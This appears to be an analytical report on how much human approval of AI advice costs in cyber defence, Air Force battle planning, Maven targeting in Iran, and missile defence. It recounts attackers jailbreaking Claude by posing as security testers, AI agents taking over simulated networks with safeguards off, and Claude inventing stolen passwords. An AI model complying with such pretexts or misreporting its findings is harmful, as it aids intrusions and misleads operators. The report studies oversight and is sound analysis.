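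Many intrusions don't depend on this interval. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group says in Computertrends' *John Hultquist, Google* that about 30% of incidents begin with an exploited flaw. In the NCSC's figures, four routes accounted for 88% of incidents at large organisations, and patching does not prevent two of them, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Fast patching also doesn't help when attackers find a flaw before its maker does. CrowdStrike reports that this happened with 42% of vulnerabilities, presumably meaning the exploited ones it tracked.

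Where patching does help, the number of flaws to review is a bigger problem than the delay in handling each one. Chris Anley (2025), in a message to the security mailing list Dailydave, put the rate of newly published flaws in 2024 at one every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year. Reviewing each for half an hour would keep six people busy on eight-hour shifts every day of the year. An AI adviser that picks out the few flaws that affect the company's own systems would save most of this work without changing anything itself. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours. A person can approve a patch in that time, and has some reason to check it first, because a careless software installation ruined Knight Capital.

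### What AI agents have done in attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an AI agent in a state-backed attack. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences. They broke into a handful of the targets.

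Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including searching networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using the stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. *Disrupting AI espionage*, a shorter account by Anthropic, puts the number of human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

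These approvals took the attackers little time. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes. If shorter reviews went with shorter tasks, review took between 3% and 5% of the total time, and removing it would have made the operation about 6% faster at most. Even a long review of a short task would have taken only 14% of the time. The attackers might still have lost hours whenever nobody was at the keyboard, but waiting was less risky for them than for a defender who leaves an alarm overnight, because their victims did not know they were there.

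Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. These human reviews probably improved the result in this case, at least in 2025.

According to *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a security blog post by flyingpenguin, nobody outside Anthropic has corroborated the company's account of the campaign, which it also detected and attributed itself. The same post describes a case with more public evidence. In June 2026 the research group OALABS published the complete session logs of an amateur who had used two AI programming agents to break into at least fourteen companies. He had little skill and an ordinary consumer subscription, so the agents added more to his ability than to his speed.

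AISI has tested what agents can do without human help. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that by May a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10. The network had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

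AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulation in which nobody had deliberately left a way through. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of the protected research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work.

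This network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, and that AISI had turned off an important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. The NCSC warned against reading the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

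The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Even the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A defender who noticed such an attack in its first hour could have approved every countermeasure by hand with hours to spare. That margin may not last, since the newer model was almost three times as fast as its predecessor. The published times also don't show how early in a run the models moved to a second machine.

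The only source for a much faster attack is David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, who told CNN in November 2026 that a swarm of AI agents had stolen a client's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports that the company did not notice for about four and a half hours and that nobody has independently verified the incident. If his account is right, no alarm prompted anyone to approve a response, so waiting for human approval did not cause the loss.

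### Does human approval now lose?

Joe Slowik, of the alerting company Dataminr, told a security conference in June 2026 that "human-only solutions are doomed to fail". His best example was React2Shell, a software flaw that attackers were exploiting within hours. Analysts working by hand might have needed days to write a report on how to respond, while a team with AI could gather the same information far faster. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, Slowik ended by saying that people would still make the decisions, with help from AI. His argument therefore supports using AI advisers over using no AI, and it leaves the advice-only defender in a fairly good position.

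An essay published by The Cipher Brief in May 2026 goes further. It argues, in terms close to Amdahl's law, that AI can reduce the time needed to observe and interpret an attack to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. A rival that removes the person completes the cycle orders of magnitude faster. When an attacker's AI can turn a flaw into a working attack in minutes, human review of the patch may be "the step that ensures we lose". The essay limits this claim to a particular class of urgent decisions and accepts human judgement for most others. It also questions what the reviewer contributes, since review adds no safety unless the person repeats some of the AI's work, and repeating all of it removes the gain in speed.

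The essay's argument is well supported for the minutes after an intruder gets in. It is weaker on patching, where its figures come from the Zero Day Clock. The essay also treats the attacker's whole operation as if it ran as fast as its fastest step, but each phase of the espionage campaign took hours, and the simulated takeover took most of a day.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, takes the opposite view. A worm is a program that copies itself between machines without human help. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) cites the Morris worm, which reached 10% of the internet within a day in 1988, and SQL Slammer, whose infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in 2003. At that rate one infected machine becomes 100,000 in under two and a half minutes. No security team could have approved a response in time then either. Hutchins adds that language models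 are among the slowest forms of automation, that most criminals have little use for them so far, and that well-known precautions stop even the fastest attacks.

His history is good evidence that machine speed isn't new. His claims about criminals are harder to check. flyingpenguin agrees with his recommendations but objects that they rest partly on private experience. It also objects that he accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times but rejects its figure for the growth in AI-assisted attacks, which comes from the same press release. Language models are slow, but this matters less than it seems to, because an agent can use ordinary programs for the fast work. In the espionage campaign, Claude ran standard scanning and password tools and made several requests a second.

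The more important difference is that a worm repeats the methods its author gave it, while an agent can try something else when one method fails. Closing the flaw a worm uses therefore stops every copy. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools when the existing ones failed. Preparation still removes many of an agent's options, but a defender can no longer assume that blocking the familiar routes is enough.

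Zero Energy is nevertheless an incomplete test of Hutchins's advice. According to flyingpenguin, Hutchins recommends Credential Guard, which isolates the login credentials stored on a machine so that an intruder there can't easily steal them. Credential Guard was part of the Windows defence that AISI turned off. The faulty router also weakened the division of the network, another precaution he recommends. Many real companies lack these protections too, partly because they are inconvenient. Redmondmag's *Why modern Windows credential security requires a new defender mindset* (2026) explains that Credential Guard blocks several older login methods, and that organisations are often surprised by how many of their systems still depend on them.

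### Rules decided in advance

An advice-only defender can avoid most of the delay by approving the response before the attack. Staff ask an AI adviser which machines an intruder could reach, which signs would reveal the intruder, and what would break if a given machine went offline. They then write a rule, such as disconnecting any laptop from the network if it starts copying passwords from memory. Ordinary software carries out the rule in about a second, and a person reviews the action afterwards.

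Commercial products already work much like this. Microsoft offers a feature that automatically isolates a workstation showing signs of an attack. It isolates only that machine, for a fixed time. Customers can exempt services that must keep running, and staff can release the machine by hand. If an AI model judges whether an attack is under way, however, the system becomes more like an agent, because people decide how far to trust the model in general but don't approve each action it triggers.

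The rule should act without waiting when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

where *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *D* is the extra damage if the defender waits for approval during a real attack, and *C* is the cost of isolating a machine by mistake. For an assumed *D* of $100,000, this gives:

| Machine | Assumed cost of a false alarm | Act without approval if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
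| One employee's laptop | $100 | 0.1% |
| A department's file server | $10,000 | 9% |
| A payment system | $100,000 | 50% |
| A factory's control system | $1 million | 91% |

For laptops, even a rule that is wrong 99 times out of 100 is worth having, at least until employees lose patience with it. For a factory, a person should usually check the alarm first, unless it is extremely reliable or the attack would do far more than $100,000 of extra damage. Automatic action is acceptable in more cases when it is easy to reverse, because that lowers *C*. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, adds that the defender must know what depends on each machine to estimate *C*.

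Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. A researcher at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, imitated the signs of a serious attack, and Microsoft's automatic defence responded by disabling every account in a company's Windows directory, including the administrators' accounts. daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, which summarises the work, reports that Microsoft still recommends keeping the feature on and adjusting it for different groups of machines. A sensible precaution would be to limit how many accounts the software may disable without a person's approval, for example to five. This would give an intruder who takes over many accounts at once more time, but that may be worth accepting to prevent attackers from shutting down the company with its own defences.

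Rules miss attacks that show none of the signs they were written to detect. An intruder with a valid password can look like an employee, and the attackers in Kennedy's account began with valid passwords. Hultquist expects AI to rewrite malicious programs on demand, which would make searching for known code less useful. Rules also protect only the machines that run the security software, and old equipment often can't run it. In Zero Energy, automated protection alone did not stop either of the two newer models in any completed run, though a stricter rule that isolated machines at the first suspicious sign might have done better.

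Letting an AI agent defend the network could cover more of these unforeseen cases, but there is still little evidence that it does. In a 2026 benchmark by the security company Simbian, the leading models fell well short of what a stand-alone defender would need, SecurityBrief US reported. Simbian sells AI for security teams, so it had no obvious reason to make AI look bad in general, but it may have wanted to show that a model alone is not enough. An advice-only defender with fast detection and good rules is therefore at little disadvantage today compared with a rival that has a defensive agent, and is vulnerable mainly to unfamiliar attacks that finish within minutes.

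## US Air Force planning experiments

Military staffs often take longer to write a plan than a commander takes to approve it, so AI can save a lot of time even when a person makes every decision. The US Air Force has measured this in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the two later rounds of 2025, software proposed *courses of action* (plans specifying which forces do what, when and against which target), and people chose among them.

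Each round of experiments lasts two weeks and takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Six companies and a team of military programmers write planning software. Battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, test it and tell the programmers what is wrong with it. The Air Force says the software in the first round, in the summer of 2025, made planning seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people made.

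### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

The second round, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), an order to deal with a target appeared on the battle manager's screen, and the software listed the available weapons from best to worst, often with reasons. The battle manager then picked one.

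Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute. The time needed to produce a set of plans fell by a factor of 120. The Air Force officially reported only a sixteenfold gain in speed, so its figure evidently measured something else.

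Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and he expected that people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. The official release, U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive and describes the software as being on a par with people in accuracy. Both accounts can be true, because people under pressure also write plans that would fail.

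The release also says that a single correction to one company's program would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is an estimate, but it suggests that about two thirds of that program's errors had the same cause. Having ten plans to choose from is less useful when their errors share a cause. If 70% of plans were valid and errors were independent, a person checking them one by one, at two minutes each, would find a valid plan in about three minutes on average. But if the program doesn't account for the weather, all ten plans may fail for that reason.

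Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading 300 options at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, three times as long as staff took to write three plans. People can therefore look at only the first few, so the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of options.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In the third round, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British staff worked on harder problems, such as protecting a disabled and drifting ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports these results:

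| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best system) |

The 97% figure is for the best system, and the account gives no average for all seven teams. The Air Force also says the software was "up to 90% faster". The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 1.9 minutes, and finishing in under one minute would require a cut of about 95% or more. The Air Force designed the problems, judged the plans and announced the results of its own programme, and it has not named the companies.

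Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, acknowledged the limits of the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given staff unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and limited time to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the best software retained in full but people partly forgot. An experienced staff planning a familiar kind of airstrike would probably do much better than 48%.

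The company behind the 97% had also rewritten the briefing package into a form that its program could process, and the one-minute figure excludes that work. Excluding it is reasonable for information such as a missile's range, which somebody can enter months ahead, but less so for a report that arrived ten minutes ago. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example of an error, and people announced events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

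The published scores rate the software's plans, not the ones people finally picked, so they provide little evidence about the effect of human review. The best system's plans were viable 97% of the time, so reviewers could improve on it by three percentage points at most. It is doubtful that staff who wrote viable plans only 48% of the time would recognise the faulty 3%, although checking a plan is often easier than writing one. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions", which gave her a good starting point but suggests that people still had work to do on the plans.

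### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force chained three tools together. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. By then the team had also had a week of practice, and Ohlund said that the data was still being analyzed.

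Sochia's figures are lower than Claude's but probably more useful, because they cover the whole job. Five or six tasks an hour is roughly ten minutes each. If the software needed only seconds, as in the earlier rounds, people spent nearly all of that time reading, choosing and passing on the result. By Amdahl's law, planning software that is 400 times as fast makes the whole process only five or six times as fast if people still do a sixth to a fifth of the original work.

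*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official account of a further round in July, gives no figures for speed or accuracy. The organisers changed the rules on the use of force during the exercise and set problems with no perfect answer. It's harder to say which plans are "viable" for such problems, and a score like 97% would depend heavily on who is judging.

### What a two-minute approval costs

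Suppose aircraft need 60 minutes to reach a target and approval takes two minutes. The planning times below come from DASH-3.

| | Planning | Approval | Flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the plan | 19 min | Included | 60 min | 79 min |
| AI adviser | 1 min | 2 min | 60 min | 63 min |
| AI agent | 1 min | None | 60 min | 61 min |

The adviser saves 16 of the 18 minutes that the agent saves, or 89%. A commander could save the other two minutes by ordering the aircraft to take off and reviewing the plan while they fly. The delay from approval matters even less in slower processes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that American forces still plan their daily air missions on a 72-hour timeline, which AI support could shorten. A two-hour review is less than 3% of 72 hours.

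By contrast, a two-minute approval takes too long if a missile will hit an airfield in one minute. Software as fast as that in DASH-2 could order the aircraft away after eight seconds, but with the approval the order would come after two minutes and eight seconds, when the missile had already landed. People would have to approve such a response beforehand, as with a pre-set rule, and the same applies to weapons that must react within seconds.

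AI advice can also give people more time to think. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Pilots who learn of a threat 20 minutes earlier can usually spend a minute considering it.

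Between these extremes, the value of a review depends on how good the software already is. The table applies the response-window model to a two-minute review by a perfect reviewer, who fixes every faulty plan.

| Share of the software's plans that are viable | Largest possible improvement | Review pays if the response window *T* is longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.43 times | 5.6 minutes |
| 90% | 1.11 times | 19 minutes |
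| 97% | 1.03 times | 66 minutes |

The model leaves out the harm a bad plan can do, though, such as killing the wrong people. If a faulty strike does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the 3% of plans that are faulty cancel almost a third of the benefit of the other 97%. A careful review would then be worthwhile even with a much shorter window. The DASH viability score also doesn't measure whether the target was the right one.

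### The Maven Smart System in Iran

American forces have used AI for targeting on a large scale in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the platform combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and another program uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and weapons that could hit them. A user can then order the strike from the same screen. Maven is an adviser under this report's definition as long as a person confirms the target and gives the order.

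The number of strikes is the best-documented part. US Central Command, which runs the campaign, counted more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. AI's contribution to that increase is harder to establish, because the number of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how well the system had performed.

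There is better evidence that Maven reduces the number of staff needed. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that rough figure is right, automating only the collection could make the work up to 33 times as fast without reducing the time people spend on analysis.

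Accuracy is less certain. In US military tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with about 84% for human analysts, Tech Brew reports. By most accounts the system has improved a great deal since, but the old figures still illustrate how much a genuine review can help. If 600 of 1,000 labels are right and a reviewer judges each one correctly 84% of the time, the reviewer removes 336 of the 400 wrong labels and, by mistake, 96 of the right ones. That raises the share of correct labels to 89%, whereas accepting everything leaves it at 60%.

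### How long a reviewer has

The military has not said how long people spend on each target. According to a GZERO Media (2026) interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Maven, the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Forces struck far fewer targets than the system could process. The table converts such daily totals into time per target, assuming that 20 people, the number used in the exercises, are on duty at every hour and do nothing but review.

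| Targets a day | One person reviews them all | Twenty people share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over the first 38 days) | 4.2 minutes each | 84 minutes each |
| 1,000 (first day) | 86 seconds each | 29 minutes each |
| 5,000 (reported capacity) | 17 seconds each | 5.8 minutes each |

The true figure could be higher or lower. A real targeting cell has other work to do, but a large command has more than 20 people and several commanders who can approve strikes. Staff had probably also examined many of the first day's targets long before the war. The times in the right-hand column are long enough for a fair check at all but the highest rate. But if one officer must sign off on every target, the middle column applies, and hiring more analysts doesn't help.

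### The objection that approval checks little

Manson describes an army targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had picked each target. She thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process gets faster. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, similarly argues that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendation without corroborating the evidence. In an interview about *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's report with the monitoring group Airwars, she adds that militaries connect several algorithms in a row, so each one builds on the errors of those before it.

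The military replies that people still make the decisions. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast. He says AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, which helps leaders make better and faster decisions. Two retired generals defend the arrangement in Task & Purpose, a military news site. Joseph Votel favours using AI in target selection because it can go through far more data than people can. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike from AI that controls it.

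These replies are about who has authority, whereas Manson and Khlaaf are worried about attention. Cooper's point about better decisions is stronger. If software takes over data collection, staff do have more time to think, as long as commanders let them use it that way. Sochia's team could have used its new tools to do one task in ten minutes and spend another forty checking it, but he praised being able to do five or six tasks instead.

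The military could settle part of this dispute by mixing known errors into the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that current evaluations of AI models provide little evidence about over-reliance by people who are under stress and short of time. DASH did put people under stress, but its published results cover speed and validity, not how many bad plans people approved.

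There is little evidence from actual strikes. According to a preliminary Pentagon inquiry, an American cruise missile probably hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting from March 2026, says the strike reportedly relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images show that the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. It was not established at that time whether AI played any part in choosing the target.

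Outdated coordinates can mislead a person as easily as a machine, and people made mistakes of this kind long before Maven. The case shows that a review has to include a look at a recent image, which takes minutes. Comparing a recommendation with the database it came from would not reveal the error, because the two would agree. It is also hard to tell whether AI makes such mistakes more common, because the records may not exist. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that the department, when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly killed civilians, said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

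Rapid approval makes sense for only some of the 13,000 targets. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a school or a barracks does not move, so a strike on it is usually worth as much an hour later, which leaves time for a ten-minute check. For fixed targets, the hurry comes mostly from the number of strikes that commanders want in a day.

More strikes a day have not so far won the war with Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Slower approval would not necessarily have produced a better outcome. The war also does not test an advice-only force against a rival whose agents order strikes by themselves,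 because Iran is not known to have had such agents.

American forces may not remain advice-only either. Anthropic, whose model Claude supplied Maven's language functions, had terms that ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "any lawful use", and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The new contract would have removed one supplier's contractual obstacle to letting AI order strikes, though the demand does not prove that the Pentagon plans to do so.

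## Missile defence, air combat and drones

A commander can usually take two minutes to approve a planned air strike, but a ship's crew may have less time than that between first seeing a missile and being hit. Navies and armies have therefore let conventional software fire defensive weapons since the 1980s.

### How much warning a ship gets

Some anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar for most of the flight. The radar first sees such a missile at a distance of roughly

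*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *d* is in kilometres and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 5, *d* is 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 800 metres a second it takes 35.

The defending missile needs some of this time to fly out. If it averages 900 metres a second, it meets the attacker at these distances from the ship:

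| Delay before launch | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 19.6 km | 12.5 km |
| 10 seconds | 18.5 km | 10.4 km |
| 30 seconds | 14.0 km | 1.9 km |
| 60 seconds | 7.2 km | Ship already hit |

An alert officer who takes ten seconds can therefore approve a shot at one missile of either type. But if four of the faster missiles arrive together and each needs a separate approval, the fourth comes five seconds after the missiles hit. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the radar identifies a missile as soon as it appears.

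A navy can also gain time by seeing farther. From a radar aircraft at 8,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is nearly 380 km away. If the aircraft detects a slow missile launched 150 km from the ship, the crew has over eight minutes to respond.

### What the operator can still override

Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, connects the ship's radar to its missile launchers. The crew enters conditions in advance, such as a target's speed, height and direction. Depending on the setting, the software either waits for a person to order the shot or fires at anything that meets the conditions. The crew can block all firing with one switch.

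Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, is the last line of defence on many ships. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires by itself, and the operator can only tell it to hold fire. It is effective to about 1.5 km, a distance that a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was not in automatic mode. The gun's setting was only part of the problem, because the crew also failed to notice the missiles until seconds before the first one hit.

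The US Army's land-based Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, has two firing modes (Hawley 2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the interceptor after launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Lower airspace is much more cluttered, so the Army at first told Patriot crews not to use this mode. It reversed that policy in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile was too complex and too fast for people to control directly.

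All of these automatic modes are pre-set rules, so an advice-only force could use them too, but it would have to accept their mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado, which the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

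Commanders then told crews to keep their launchers on standby. The software could still choose a target, but nothing would fire until a person made a launcher ready. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the units to make their launchers ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18. The human step failed because the officer either did not know or had forgotten that his order would let the system fire.

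A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery largely on its own. Patriot's operation was also "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

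Poor training had made the problem worse. The Army said in a briefing that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at tracking everything else in the air (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). One general described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also says that the Army cut crews' training and experience after 1991, and he argues that a supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is poorly trained.

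The same task force called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. All nine engagements of enemy missiles succeeded or probably did. The other two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet across 41,000 sorties, two errors amount to one per 20,500 sorties. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and the number of errors had stayed the same, friendly aircraft would have made up 0.2% of the engagements. A firing rule can therefore work well in a heavy attack but badly when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

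The rule for isolating computers without approval gives a rough idea of whether automatic firing was worth it. If requiring approval would have saved both aircraft but let all nine missiles through, automatic firing was better as long as the average missile would have done more than 2/9 as much harm as shooting down an aircraft. If requiring approval would have let only one missile through, that missile would have had to do more than twice as much harm as shooting down an aircraft.

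After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot. Hawley says that getting this authorisation is often too slow against ballistic missiles, and that the requirement effectively took Patriot out of the war. The delay did no harm because no more missiles came.

People also make fatal mistakes when they decide whether to fire. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing. Better use of the system's data could have saved the aircraft.

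### Air combat

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its AlphaDogfight trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered AI agents in simulated gun fights between F-16 fighters. The winning agent, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The conditions favoured the agent. It received its opponent's exact position and movement, while the pilot had to follow the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. It also made aggressive head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because of the danger of collision. That danger did not exist in the simulator. Two jets approaching head-on, each at 200 metres a second, close the last 900 metres between them in just over two seconds, and an agent with exact position data can aim in that time.

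Fast, accurate aiming therefore probably did more to win the match than clever manoeuvres, though choosing the head-on pass was a good tactical decision under those rules. Nobody repeated the match with an artificial reaction delay, like the one OpenAI gave its Dota 2 system, or with the imperfect information that real sensors provide, so the 5–0 score doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

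In December 2022, AI agents flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, which is a modified F-16. In September 2023, they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said the safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights, but did not publish who won. These flights show that agents can control a fighter safely at close range, but do not confirm the simulator result.

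At longer range, people can approve the shot more easily. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second takes a minute to cover 60 km, so a pilot who takes three seconds to decide to fire loses little. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the AI company Helsing had an agent fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. In an Australian test that December, an uncrewed MQ-28 jet destroyed a target drone with a missile after a crew in another aircraft authorised the shot.

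An adviser could tell a pilot when to fire a long-range missile, as the Gripen agent does, because that advice stays useful for several seconds. It could not do the agent's other task, manoeuvring the aircraft. In a gun fight, a recommended turn may be out of date before the pilot has made it.

### Why autonomy is spreading in Ukraine

Drones account for around 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. People steer most of the small attack drones by radio, using video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the link, and so can hills or buildings as the drone descends. If the link is lost 300 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 km/h still has about 11 seconds to travel. The operator could react many times in 11 seconds, but has no picture or control without the link.

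With automatic terminal guidance, the operator selects a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it after the signal fails. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS put the success rate at 10% to 20% without this guidance and 70% to 80% with it. The lower range roughly agrees with Watling and Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI, who reported the same year that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

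Both sets of figures rely heavily on accounts from the Ukrainian side, including people with an interest in the technology's success, and neither comes from a controlled trial. The guided drones may also have gone to better crews or easier targets. If the CSIS figures are right, though, a hit takes about 1.3 drones instead of nearly 7. At $400 per drone, each hit would cost about $530 plus the guidance equipment, instead of $2,700. The same number of operators could achieve five times as many hits.

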